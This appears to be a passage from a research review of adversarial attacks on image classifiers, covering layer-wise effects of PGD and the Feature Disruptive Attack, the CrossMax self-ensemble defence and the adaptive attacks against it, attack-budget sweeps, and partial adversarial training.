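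De-correlation is therefore not a general property of convolutional networks. The conflict may come from the training data. If the inner layers of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ResNet152 had never trained on CIFAR-10, its later layers would not necessarily rely on the directions that a CIFAR-10 probe reads at a middle layer. Neither paper tests this explanation. On the separate question of which layers benefit most from adversarial training, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow trained only part of a network adversarially in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* and found that early layers matter more for robustness.

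### What an ordinary attack leaves intact

A successful attack may still leave much of the original image's content in the deep activations. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, examined this using feature inversion, which searches for an image whose activation at a chosen layer matches a given activation. When they inverted the activations of images attacked with PGD, the results looked remarkably like those for the clean images. They attributed this to the objective of ordinary attacks, which is only to change the class scores and does not directly reward removing other traces of the original image.

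Their alternative, the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA), targets the activations at every nonlinearity in the network. In a convolutional network, an activation has several numbers at each position in the image, one for each channel. For the clean image, FDA puts the numbers above the average for their position into a group A_l, which it treats as supporting the current prediction, and the numbers below the average into a group B_l. It then solves

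maximise Σ_l [log‖h_l(x + δ) on B_l‖ − log‖h_l(x + δ) on A_l‖] over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attack weakens features that were strong in the clean image and strengthens those that were weak, without using the class scores. It treats high activations as support for the prediction, which isn't always true, but Ganeshan and colleagues found the approximation good enough in practice.

They compared FDA with three versions of PGD that differed only in their objective. Each attack had a budget of 8/255 and took ten steps. For 1,000 images, they measured the cosine distance between the clean and attacked activations just before the class scores. This distance is 0 if the activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

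They also tested whether a captioning system could still describe the attacked images. They made the perturbations using an Inception-V3 classifier and gave the images to Show-and-Tell, a captioning system that started from the same classifier but was trained further. The CIDEr score measures how well its captions agree with human ones.

| Attack | Cosine distance, ResNet-152 | Cosine distance, Inception-V3 | CIDEr score of captions |
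|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 103.2 |
| PGD away from the predicted class | 0.49 | 0.51 | 48.0 |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner objective | 0.37 | 0.41 | not reported |
| PGD towards the least likely class | 0.60 | 0.49 | 47.1 |
| FDA | 0.81 | 0.55 | 4.9 |

PGD roughly halved the caption score, so only part of the original content survived. FDA reduced the score almost to the 2.8 that the system got for white noise. In Inception-V3, however, FDA and the version of PGD that pushes away from the predicted class produced nearly equal cosine distances. The size of the change in direction therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much useful information remains. It would also help to know the distance between two unrelated clean images, which Steinberg and Munro used to scale their measurements.

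The attacks look much more alike when judged only by success rate. At a budget of 4/255, PGD away from the predicted class changed ResNet-152's prediction on 99.5% of images, PGD with the Carlini–Wagner objective on 99.6%, and FDA on 97.7%. But the originally predicted class fell to an average rank of 380 among the 1,000 classes after FDA, 247 after PGD away from the predicted class, and only 22 after PGD with the Carlini–Wagner objective.

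In PNASNet, another ImageNet classifier, FDA also changed the direction of activations at inner layers much more than PGD did. Ganeshan and colleagues report the same trend for other networks and budgets. How much each layer changes therefore depends on the attacker's objective as well as on the network and the budget. But comparing the two attacks doesn't show whether the effect of either one shifts to different layers as ε grows.

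### CrossMax and the cost of fooling every layer

If an attack on the last layer leaves the others mostly unaffected, an attacker who must fool all of them has to combine several perturbations within one budget. Suppose a network has three groups of layers, and the best perturbations for these groups have unrelated sign patterns. The attacker can give each pixel value the sign that at least two of the three patterns share. This combined perturbation matches any one pattern at about three quarters of the pixel values and opposes it at the rest, so it has half the effect on each group that an attack on that group alone would have. The attacker needs twice the ε to get the full effect on all three groups.

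In this example, fooling every layer takes only twice as large a perturbation as fooling the last layer, so an attacker allowed more than that could still succeed. The attacker may not even need to fool every layer if the network averages the layers' scores, because raising one layer's score for the wrong class high enough may outweigh all the others.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a method called CrossMax to prevent this. It combines the scores of several classifiers, which may be separate networks or the probes on different layers of one network:

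1. From each classifier's scores, subtract that classifier's highest score, so its preferred class gets 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any classifier now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median of the resulting scores. When the classifiers are layers of one network, take a high-ranking score instead, usually the third highest, because early layers are less accurate.
4. Choose the class with the highest result.

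In an example that takes the median of three classifiers, an attack has made the last layer's classifier strongly favour "car", but the other two still favour "dog".

| Classifier | Original scores (dog, car, cat) | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 4, 1, 2 | 0, −3, −2 | 0, −3, 0 |
| Late layer | 5, 2, 1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, −2 |
| Last layer | 2, 14, 1 | −12, 0, −13 | −12, 0, −11 |

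The original scores average 3.7 for dog, 5.7 for car and 1.3 for cat, so averaging would give "car". The medians after step 2 are 0, −3 and −2, so CrossMax gives "dog". The median of the original scores would also give "dog", but Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that the subtractions made a large difference under attack. At 4/255, robust accuracy was 4% with no subtraction, 4% with step 1 alone, 0% with step 2 alone and 22% with both. With the two subtractions in reverse order, it was 0%.

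Fort and Lakshminarayanan then applied CrossMax to the layers of a single network, a setup they call a self-ensemble. They tested ResNet152 and ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 as ε increased. The last layer alone lost its robust accuracy at around 3/255, whereas the self-ensemble kept some at 5/255. They took this as an early sign that CrossMax can use de-correlation as a defence.

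The ordinary average of all the layers' scores also failed at around 3/255, so using more layers didn't by itself force the attack to use a larger perturbation. It helped only when the rule for combining the scores limited the influence of any one layer. The curve records only whether the combined answer was correct, not which layers were wrong at each ε, so it isn't evidence that the attack moves through the network as ε grows.

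### Stronger attacks on CrossMax

Besides using CrossMax, the full defence gives the network copies of the image at four resolutions, with random noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's best version without adversarial training combined three self-ensembles and had a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

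These figures greatly overestimated the defence's robustness. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) showed in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence suffers from gradient masking. Nearby adversarial examples still exist, but the defence's gradients are a poor guide to them, so an attack that follows the gradient has trouble finding them.

Some of the gradient masking comes from the random changes to the input, which make the loss jump from one evaluation to the next. CrossMax adds to it because the final score for a class depends on whichever layer currently ranks third. The gradient therefore carries information about only a few layers, and a different layer may rank third after the attacker's next step. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had seen this constant change as a form of protection and believed their ablations made accidental gradient masking very unlikely.

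Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and ran AutoAttack on 100 test images, which left a robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They then built a stronger attack in stages. On CIFAR-10, PGD with 500 steps lowered accuracy to 54.0%. Next, they replaced CrossMax with an ordinary average, attacked that easier model and used the resulting images against the real defence, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over several random versions of the input lowered it to 27.5%. Finally, they refined the perturbations directly against CrossMax, restarting several times.

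The first version of their paper reported final accuracies of 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, but these figures depended on a programming error that let the attack exceed its limit of 8/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that each new round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the perturbation grew to about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after all twenty. The code enforced the limit correctly within a single round, so the error shouldn't affect the 54.0% and 32.6% figures.

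Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and published a corrected version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. When they enforced the budget properly, robust accuracy was 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, a little higher than they first reported but much lower than under AutoAttack.

Fort argues that a stronger version of the defence would do better. Using all 54 layers at which he placed classifiers in ResNet152, he measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own adaptive attack. He also suggests that some successful attacks on this version change what the image appears to show. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, one changed from "house" to "road" and the other from "sea" to "mountain", and the audience mostly agreed with the network's wrong answers. This was an informal test with only two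 images and blurry categories from a short list of classes, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

CrossMax also fails when it combines separate networks instead of layers. In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, KellerJordan attacked the ordinary average of a set of separately trained models, then used the resulting images against a CrossMax ensemble of the same models. The CrossMax ensemble's robust accuracy fell from about 77% to about 2%.

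*Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025) used the released code to test the layer-based version on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, PGD and geometric patterns laid over the image. The self-ensemble consistently outperformed the last layer alone in the harder tests, but Jabary concluded that it couldn't provide robustness without adversarial training.

The stronger attacks refute the claim that the defence is robust at 8/255, but not the probe measurements. In the probe measurements, the attack succeeded against the layer it targeted and the other probes classified the resulting images, so neither CrossMax nor gradient masking in the full defence affects the results.

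The attacks weaken the inference that fooling many layers must take a large perturbation. When CrossMax uses the third-highest score for each class, it ignores the two highest, so one or two layers with extreme scores can't decide the answer. Perturbations that fool the ordinary average and then CrossMax must therefore have changed the scores at several layers. Zhang and colleagues found such perturbations for many images within 8/255. Although Fort and Lakshminarayanan observed that an attack on one layer may leave the others unaffected, an attack designed to fool many layers still succeeds within that limit.

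## What changes when an image attack is made stronger

Few experiments vary the strength of an image attack and examine every layer. The most direct one multiplied existing perturbations by up to four and found that doubling them made a strong reaction in any given layer about twice as likely. It didn't show the effect moving to different layers. A larger perturbation can push more layers past a threshold without changing the relative size of the effect across layers, so counting affected layers isn't enough to determine where an attack acts.

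### A direct sweep on VGG-16

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023), Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and compared its 13 convolutional layers at five attack strengths. A short version from 2022 used 93 successful attacks on a pool of 1,000 images. For the longer version, they drew five images from each of 1,000 classes and found adversarial examples for 48% of them.

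They used DLFuzz, a tool for testing neural networks, which looks for the δ that solves

maximise (c₁ + … + c_K) − c + λ(n₁ + … + n_m) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here c is the score of the class the network predicts for the clean image, c₁ to c_K are the scores of the leading alternatives, n₁ to n_m are the activations of selected inner units, and λ sets the weight given to those activations. The first part is an ordinary attack. The second part rewards higher inner activations even if they don't help change the label, because testers want to switch on as many units as possible. DLFuzz may therefore disturb inner layers more than PGD would at the same ε.

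At each layer, the researchers computed a Grad-CAM heatmap, which marks the areas of the image that contribute most to a prediction. They measured the cosine similarity between the heatmaps for the clean and attacked images, which is 1 if the two patterns match. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the perturbation. They counted a layer as compromised if its similarity under attack was lower than its median similarity under noise.

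Deeper layers generally deviated more under both noise and attack. The two most susceptible layers were Block4_Conv1 and Block5_Conv1, the eighth and eleventh of the 13. In the 2022 version, Renkhoff and colleagues reported a 40% chance of compromising a layer at DLFuzz's standard strength and an 80% chance at twice that strength.

"Strength" in these experiments means the factor used to scale a perturbation, not the attack budget. DLFuzz found one perturbation per image, and the researchers multiplied it by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 without running a new search. The direction therefore stayed the same, and a perturbation scaled by 0.25 may no longer have fooled the network.

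The 2023 version's account of the rise is confusing. It puts the chance at about 40% for the lowest strength, then says that it reaches 80% at strengths "greater than 2 or less than 0.25", but 0.25 was the lowest strength tested. The heatmap similarity curves for 0.25, 2 and 4 were very similar, and those for 0.5 and 1 were almost identical, so the chance was probably near 80% at 0.25, 2 and 4, and near 40% at 0.5 and 1.

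If so, the perturbation disturbed the layers more at a quarter of its full size than at half, and about as much as a perturbation sixteen times larger than the quarter-size one. The first-order account predicts the opposite for activations, and Renkhoff and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. An error in scaling or labelling the images could produce this pattern. The increase between strengths 1 and 2 is more credible, since the two versions broadly agree on it.

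Even the 40% figure is puzzling. Half of the noisy images fall below the noise median by definition, so an attack that disturbed a layer as much as noise would compromise it about 50% of the time. A 40% chance means that the attack disturbed the layers less than noise did by this measure. Yet in the 2022 version, most layers also had noticeably lower median similarities under attack than under noise, so at least half of the attacked images must count as compromised in those layers. Both findings could hold only if the chance was far below 50% in the remaining layers.

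Heatmap similarity is also an imprecise way to locate an attack. Grad-CAM uses gradients passed back from the output, so a change in the late layers can alter an early layer's heatmap even if the early activation hardly changes. If the heatmap shows support for the predicted class, it may change at every layer because the prediction changed from "dog" to "car". The formula in the 2023 version also keeps only the sign of each gradient, so a shift from 0.001 to −0.001 counts as much as a shift from 1 to −1. Some images fooled the network without any layer counting as compromised, so the measure can miss whatever caused the error.

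### Why more layers can fail without a shift

A simple threshold model shows how a stronger attack can fool more layers without changing location. Let m be the margin by which a layer's probe favours the correct class on the clean image. Suppose the attack lowers this margin by s for each unit of ε. To first order, the margin under attack is m − sε, so the probe makes an error once

ε > m / s.

In an invented example, three layers each have a margin of 2, and their sensitivities s are 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Their thresholds are therefore 20, 10 and 2, respectively.

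| ε | Early layer's margin | Middle layer's margin | Last layer's margin | Probes fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1 | none |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 | −3 | last |
| 15 | 0.5 | −1 | −13 | middle and last |
| 25 | −0.5 | −3 | −23 | all three |

The last layer loses ten times as much margin as the early layer in every row, so the relative loss across layers stays the same. But an experimenter who recorded only which probes failed would see the damage spread from the last layer back to the first. Nothing in the model has a limited capacity, yet it would look as if the attack had exhausted the last layer and moved on to earlier ones.

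The order of failure also depends on the margins. If the margins were 0.1, 1 and 2 instead, the thresholds would be 1, 5 and 2, and the early probe would fail first despite being the least sensitive. This could easily happen in practice, because early probes are often right by only a small margin even on clean images. Experimenters can avoid the problem by reporting the margin itself at every layer and budget.

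The same reasoning applies to the VGG-16 results if the noise threshold is fixed. But in the 2023 version, each attack strength has its own threshold, taken from noise of matching strength. A higher chance of compromise then means that the deviation grew faster under attack than under noise. That would be a real nonlinear effect, but it could occur equally at all layers. Renkhoff and colleagues name the same two layers as most susceptible without distinguishing between strengths.

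### Surplus budget

Once an attack has changed the label, the rest of its budget is surplus. If an image needs a change of 2/255 in some direction and the attacker may use 8/255, three quarters of the budget is surplus. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label changes, usually by making the network more confident in its wrong answer. In this example, the change in every inner layer is then, to first order, four times as large as the error required. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small change that succeeds, so it leaves little surplus. This may be why it disturbed the inner layers least in Steinberg and Munro's comparison.

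Surplus can make up most of a typical budget. In the L2 attacks by Yun and colleagues, accuracy fell to 6% at a budget of 0.2 and to zero at 0.6. Most of the images fooled at 0.6 therefore needed at most a third of that budget.

A medical-imaging study seems to show much more surplus. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, ran seven attacks on seven networks using images of tissue, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. They raised ε from 2/255 to 32/255, yet the success rate barely changed:

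| Networks | Attack computed on | Success rate across all five budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | the same network | 93.1–94.1% |
| Convolutional | another convolutional network | 75.5–79.0% |
| Transformers | the same network | 99.5–100% |
| Transformers | another transformer | 91.4–92.8% |

The flat curves may reflect poor accuracy on clean images. The networks had ImageNet weights that Curl and colleagues didn't fine-tune on medical images, and the study counted an attack as successful whenever the attacked image was misclassified. A network that has never learned to distinguish nine types of tissue would get about 89% of images wrong by guessing, even without an attack. If the curves do show the effect of the attacks, nearly every attack that succeeded at 32/255 would also have succeeded at 2/255, so at least fifteen sixteenths of the larger perturbation was unnecessary. The study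 measured only the final predictions, so it can't show where in the network any extra perturbation acted.

How PGD uses surplus perturbation budget depends on its loss function. When the network is already wrong, multiplying all its class scores by a constant greater than 1 increases the usual cross-entropy loss, so the attacker gains by enlarging the activations that feed the last layer. AutoAttack also uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which doesn't change when the scores are shifted or rescaled (*Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, 2024), so an attacker who uses it gains nothing from this scaling. The two losses could therefore produce different layer profiles at a large ε even if both attacks change every label, though this is only a prediction from the formulas.

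A larger ε can make an attack less effective. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers for marks on paper ballots, the robust accuracy of a VGG-16 rose from zero at ε = 64/255 to 45.3% at ε = 255/255. Since the best possible attack can't weaken as ε grows, the search must have missed perturbations that were still available. If such a search is used to measure a layer profile, the profile may change because the attack failed rather than because a stronger attack acts on different layers.

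### More steps at the same ε

Optimisation steps are a second kind of budget. In work presented at the ICLR conference, Hou, Gao and Liu (2026), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, tracked every layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 during an iterative attack. If a_t is a layer's activation at step t, they measured

‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖ / ‖a_t‖,

which is the relative change since the previous step. It fell quickly in all layers, but at different rates. The changes were also much smaller in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one.

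This measure compares each attacked activation with the one from the previous step, not with the clean activation, so it only suggests how the layer profile might change. Suppose two layers both change by 8% in the first step. One then changes by 4%, 2% and 1%, and the other by 6%, 4.5% and 3.4%. If all the changes point the same way and the activations stay about the same size, the first layer has moved 15% after four steps and the second about 22%. The profile was flat after one step but is uneven after four, even though ε is the same. If the later steps partly cancel each other, as they can when PGD moves a pixel value back and forth, the difference may be smaller or disappear.

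The first few steps also increase the size of the perturbation, so until it reaches its limit, adding steps is partly like raising ε. To isolate the effect of extra steps, an experimenter should record the perturbation's size at each step and compare steps after it has stopped growing.

The later changes may contribute little to the attack's success. Hou and colleagues built a version of PGD that recomputes a layer only if its input has changed by more than a chosen fraction since the last step, and otherwise reuses the old output. Its success rate was similar to or higher than that of existing attacks, with much less computation. In adversarial training, it gave similar results with 30% of the usual computation.

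### Layer profiles of vision transformers

Image transformers also show larger effects in later layers, at least under one attack setting. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, studied ViT-B, a 12-layer model that splits each image into patches. The final activation of its summary token, CLS, represents the whole image. They altered each of 500 ImageNet images until its final CLS activation closely matched that of a randomly chosen target image.

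The cosine similarity between the clean and attacked CLS activations stayed high in layers 0 to 2, declined gradually in layers 3 to 8 and dropped sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the attacked activation also became more like the target's. The patch tokens showed the same general pattern. In the first three layers, 80–100% of them had a similarity above 0.8.

In a separate measure, Islam and colleagues ranked the units in each layer by activation times gradient and calculated what share of the top units for the attacked image were not among the top units for the clean one. For the top 2% of units, this share peaked at 60–70% in the later layers, then fell steeply in the last layer or two. They suggest that the representations converge near the output as the network concentrates on features of particular classes.

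CLS similarity drops sharply partly because the attack directly optimises the final CLS activation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's results for convolutional networks suggest that an attack on a middle layer might give a different profile. Islam and colleagues varied the share of top units they counted from 0.1% to 2%, but this changes the measure, not the attack. A comparable sweep over ε in a vision transformer is hard to find, if one has been published at all.

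Earlier work summarised in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* found a similar profile in convolutional networks. Clean and attacked representations were typically similar in early layers, but in undefended networks the similarity approached zero at the final layer. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that adversarial training made the two representations much more alike. It also varied the attack budget, but during training, so it compared networks with different weights.

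### How to test for a shift

A sound test needs a measure of location that doesn't rise merely because every layer changes more. Let r_l(ε) be the relative change at layer l. Its share of the total is

p_l(ε) = r_l(ε) / Σ_k r_k(ε),

and the average depth of the effect is D(ε) = Σ_l l · p_l(ε). If the relative changes at three layers are 1%, 2% and 8%, D is 2.64. It stays there if doubling ε doubles all three changes. But if the last layer is close to saturation and reaches only 10% instead of 16%, D falls to 2.5. The effect has then shifted slightly towards the earlier layers, although the change grew at every layer and is still largest at the last. Experimenters should also repeat the calculation with the distance between clean images as the unit, since a large component shared by all activations can distort relative change.

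The experimenter should then compute D at each ε for both a single perturbation scaled up, as in the VGG-16 study, and a new PGD attack run at that ε. If D shifts only for the new attacks, it shifts because the attacker chose a new direction. If the loss under the new attacks ever falls as ε rises, as in the ballot experiment, the search is too weak for the comparison.

A third set of attacks would use the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Comparing these with full-budget attacks would show how much of the profile comes from perturbation beyond what is needed to change the label. If D is the same for the smallest successful attacks on easy and difficult images but changes when the attacker uses the full budget, then the shift comes from what happens after the label has changed and has little to do with how much perturbation an error requires.

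The experimenter needs to use the same images at every ε. If they analyse only successful attacks, the results at a small ε come from images that are easy to fool, while those at a large ε include nearly all images. D could then shift because the sample changed, even if D stayed constant for each image.

The baseline for an attack is random noise of the same size. Randomly adding or subtracting exactly ε at each pixel value matches a full-budget attack in both L-infinity and L2 norm, unless some values hit the limits of their valid range. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, as in the VGG-16 study, matches the L2 norm but changes some pixel values by much more. Experimenters need this baseline at every ε because noise can disturb a network's internal patterns without changing its prediction. Yun and colleagues set their detector to flag 5% of clean images, then added noise that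 left the prediction unchanged. The detector flagged 4.5% of images with noise at 8/255 but 17.5% at 32/255.

No sweep described so far meets all these conditions. The VGG-16 study kept the direction fixed and used an unreliable measure of location. The sweeps of detector scores on ResNet-110 and of CrossMax accuracy covered several attack budgets but didn't record the change at each layer. A better test shouldn't require much compute. Running 50 PGD steps on 1,000 images at each of ten budgets takes 500,000 forward and backward passes, as many as training a network for ten epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

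## Which layers make image models vulnerable

Researchers have retrained parts of image classifiers and left the rest alone to find out which layers a developer must change to stop an attack. They found that robustness depends heavily on the early and middle layers, even though attacks do most of their visible damage near the output. This may be because early layers pass on small changes that later layers amplify. Each experiment used only one attack budget (ε) per dataset, so the results don't show whether the important layers change as ε grows.

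### Block-wise retraining

Siddiqui and Breuel divided VGG and ResNet classifiers into six modules, splitting them at the layers that reduce the image's resolution. They trained a network on clean images, chose a cut-off between two modules, and reset every module on one side to random weights. They then retrained that side on attacked images while keeping the other side frozen. They also did the reverse, starting from an adversarially trained network and retraining one side on clean images.

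The experiments covered VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 9,500 training images. The training attack used seven PGD steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and the test attack used 200 steps. ResNet-50 was the only model tested on the full ImageNet, with a one-step training attack at 4/255.

On CIFAR-10, the networks were robust only if their early layers had been trained on attacked images (adversarial training). Retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy. Siddiqui and Breuel also moved the boundary between adversarially trained and clean-trained layers through ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The first layer brought the largest gain in robustness, and the gains levelled off after the seventh. When they tried every combination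 of modules, median robust accuracy dropped whenever the initial modules had not been adversarially trained.

The layers that mattered most were deeper in networks for larger images. Later modules mattered more on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the middle modules also mattered a lot. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that a network has to combine information from a wider area when the object covers more pixels. They also point out that the first modules contain few of the network's weights, so retraining them may not be enough for a harder task.

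### Partial adversarial training

Bakiskan and colleagues ran a finer version of this experiment on a ResNet and a VGG for CIFAR-10, moving the cut-off one layer at a time. They used 10 PGD steps in training and 100 in testing, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in both. After ordinary training, their ResNet correctly classified 94.5% of clean images but none under attack. After full adversarial training, it correctly classified 84.0% of clean images and 48.4% under attack. The table shows robust accuracy for partly retrained versions. Stage 1 includes the first convolutional layer.

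| Layers before the cut-off | Layers after the cut-off | Cut-off after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| retrained on attacked images | frozen after clean training | 13.6% | 29.8% | 45.8% |
| frozen after clean training | retrained on attacked images | 43.1% | 17.5% | failed to learn |
| frozen after adversarial training | retrained on clean images | 1.4% | 12.5% | 29.3% |
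| retrained on clean images | frozen after adversarial training | 0.2% | 0% | below 0.1% |

To check whether resetting and retraining layers harms a network by itself, Bakiskan and colleagues also retrained the reset layers with the same kind of training as before. The adversarially trained ResNet's robust accuracy then stayed between about 45% and 49%, so retraining alone can't explain the large drops.

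The results for the cut-off after stage 3 agree best with Siddiqui and Breuel. Adversarially retraining the network's first three stages recovered almost all of the robustness, while retraining the last stage and the final linear layer in the same way left its accuracy at chance. The number of weights can't explain this difference, because the first three stages hold only about a quarter of the ResNet's 11.2 million parameters if its layers have the standard widths for that size.

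The comparison reverses when the cut-off is after stage 1. Adversarially retraining only the first stage gave 13.6% accuracy under attack and just 17% clean accuracy, while keeping the clean-trained first stage and retraining everything else gave 43.1% under attack. Retraining the very first layers is therefore not enough to make a network robust, and later layers can largely compensate for a clean-trained first stage if enough of them adapt.

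A robust early part doesn't guarantee a robust late part either. In the first and third rows, the layers before the cut-off had adversarial training and the layers after it had clean training, but the two parts trained in a different order. With the cut-off after stage 2, robust accuracy was 29.8% when the early layers trained last and 12.5% when the late layers did. Early layers that train last can presumably learn to keep the perturbation out of directions that the frozen late layers are sensitive to, while late layers that train last on clean images can develop new sensitivities. The comparison is imperfect because clean accuracy was also much lower when the early layers trained last, at 52% instead of 90%.

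Bakiskan and colleagues also retrained one layer at a time and found that retraining a single early layer on clean images can remove most of a network's robustness. Retraining only the first convolutional layer of the robust ResNet this way lowered its robust accuracy from 48.4% to 14.1%. Retraining only the last convolutional layer lowered it to 39.2%, and retraining only the final linear layer lowered it to 45.1%. In the robust VGG, retraining only the second convolutional layer on clean images lowered robust accuracy from 42.5% to 2.1%. But adversarially retraining any one layer of the clean-trained ResNet never raised its robust accuracy above 10%, the rate for random guessing.

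The study's main argument is based on loss, because accuracy near zero doesn't reveal improvement. When the researchers kept the first stage of an adversarially trained network and retrained the rest on clean images, accuracy under attack was only 1.4%, but the loss was 19.8, compared with 38.1 for the ordinary network. The loss fell exponentially as they kept more adversarially trained layers, with the steepest drop over the first few.

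The fall in loss may overstate the importance of those layers, because loss also falls when a network becomes less confident in its wrong answers. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, without any real robustness. Bakiskan and colleagues reasonably count lower confidence in the wrong answer as an increase in robustness, but it doesn't mean that the network gets more images right. They also ran each experiment only once and give no error bars.

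### Where adversarial training reduces the growth

Bakiskan and colleagues then followed perturbations through the fully clean-trained and fully adversarially trained networks. After each convolutional layer, they measured the relative change, which they call the perturbation-to-signal ratio, and converted its average to decibels, where a tenfold difference in norm is 20 decibels.

Let r_l be the relative change at layer l in the clean-trained network and s_l the one in the robust network, with amplification ratios a_k and b_k. If both attacks begin with the same relative change to the image, the gap in decibels is

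20 log₁₀(r_l / s_l) = Σ_{k≤l} 20 log₁₀(a_k / b_k).

Each layer's contribution to the gap depends on how much less it amplifies the change in the robust network than in the clean-trained one. For example, a layer with a ratio of 2 in the clean-trained network and 1 in the robust one widens the gap by 6 decibels. If the ratios are 1.2 and 1, the gap widens by 1.6 decibels.

The gap grew quickly in the early layers and more slowly in the later ones. Adversarial training therefore reduced amplification at many depths, but most strongly near the input. Bakiskan and colleagues conclude that a perturbation can grow out of control unless the network weakens it early. They think this is also why late layers couldn't learn when too many layers trained on clean images came before them.

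### The distance to a feature collision

Failing to train robust late layers doesn't prove that no such layers exist. One way to examine what is possible in principle is to treat the first layers of a network as a feature extractor h, and ask how far an attacker must move two images before h gives both the same output. Bhagoji and colleagues introduced this distance in earlier work. In symbols, it is the smallest ε for which

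h(x₁ + δ₁) = h(x₂ + δ₂), with ‖δ₁‖ ≤ ε and ‖δ₂‖ ≤ ε.

If x₁ shows a dog and x₂ a car, an attacker with this budget can make the later layers receive the same input for both. The classifier then gives both images the same label, which must be wrong for at least one of them. The distances between images of different classes therefore limit the robust accuracy of any classifier that uses h.

This distance can't reveal a weakness in an injective extractor, one that never gives two different inputs the same output. An attacker can make two images' outputs match only by making the images themselves identical, so by this measure the extractor adds no vulnerability beyond what was already in the pixels. It counts as perfectly robust even if it stretches some perturbations a thousandfold, because later layers could in principle undo the stretching.

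In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, Wang and Cullina (2026) point out that this makes the method uninformative for most layers of a convolutional network, because these layers usually output many more values than the image contains. For example, a layer with 64 channels at a resolution of 32 by 32 turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 65,536. The original distance attributes all of the vulnerability to layers that reduce the number of dimensions.

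Their solution is to pass the features through a random linear projection R to a space with fewer dimensions and to look for collisions in Rh(x) instead. A small example shows why this helps. Let two images be (0, 0) and (1, 0), so that only the first number tells them apart, and let the attacker change each number by at most ε. Compare an extractor that leaves both numbers alone with one that multiplies the second by 100. Both are injective, so the original distance is 0.5 for each. Now suppose that the projection adds the two features together:

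| Extractor | Distance before projection | Distance after projection |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (x₁, 100x₂) | 0.5 | about 0.005 |

The projection makes the stretching matter because R is random and can't compensate for it, as a trained layer might. Wang and Cullina report that the revised distance gives non-trivial information about how well a layer's features would support a robust classifier. However, a low score on this measure of feature quality doesn't rule out that a later layer could repair the features.

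Block-wise retraining tests whether the remaining layers can learn to be robust with a given training method. Bakiskan and colleagues achieved 43.1% with a clean-trained first stage, and another way of scoring features is consistent with that result. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) compares features in the second convolutional layer of clean-trained and adversarially trained networks. The clean-trained features were less robust, but not fragile enough to rule out a robust classifier built on them. The difference was larger in higher layers, where fragile features could limit the classifier's robustness.

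### What adversarial training changes in the layers

Adversarial training can produce a first layer that blocks some perturbations completely. An adversarially trained MNIST network from 2017, the one whose accuracy dropped sharply just beyond its training budget, used only three of its 32 first-layer filters. Each of the three had a single nonzero weight, so at every pixel it computed

ReLU(αx − β).

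With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a black pixel (value 0) gives an output of 0, and the output stays at 0 if the attacker raises the pixel to 0.3. Raising it to 0.6 changes the output to 0.1. White pixels aren't protected in this way, since lowering one from 1 to 0.7 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.2.

A filter of this kind could shift the layer profile as ε grows, because it blocks changes to dark pixels that are below a threshold and lets larger ones through. It may also have contributed to the network's sudden loss of accuracy, although the experiment didn't record activations at different budgets. The filters can't explain all of the network's robustness. When the researchers manually added the features seen in the robust networks to other networks, without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

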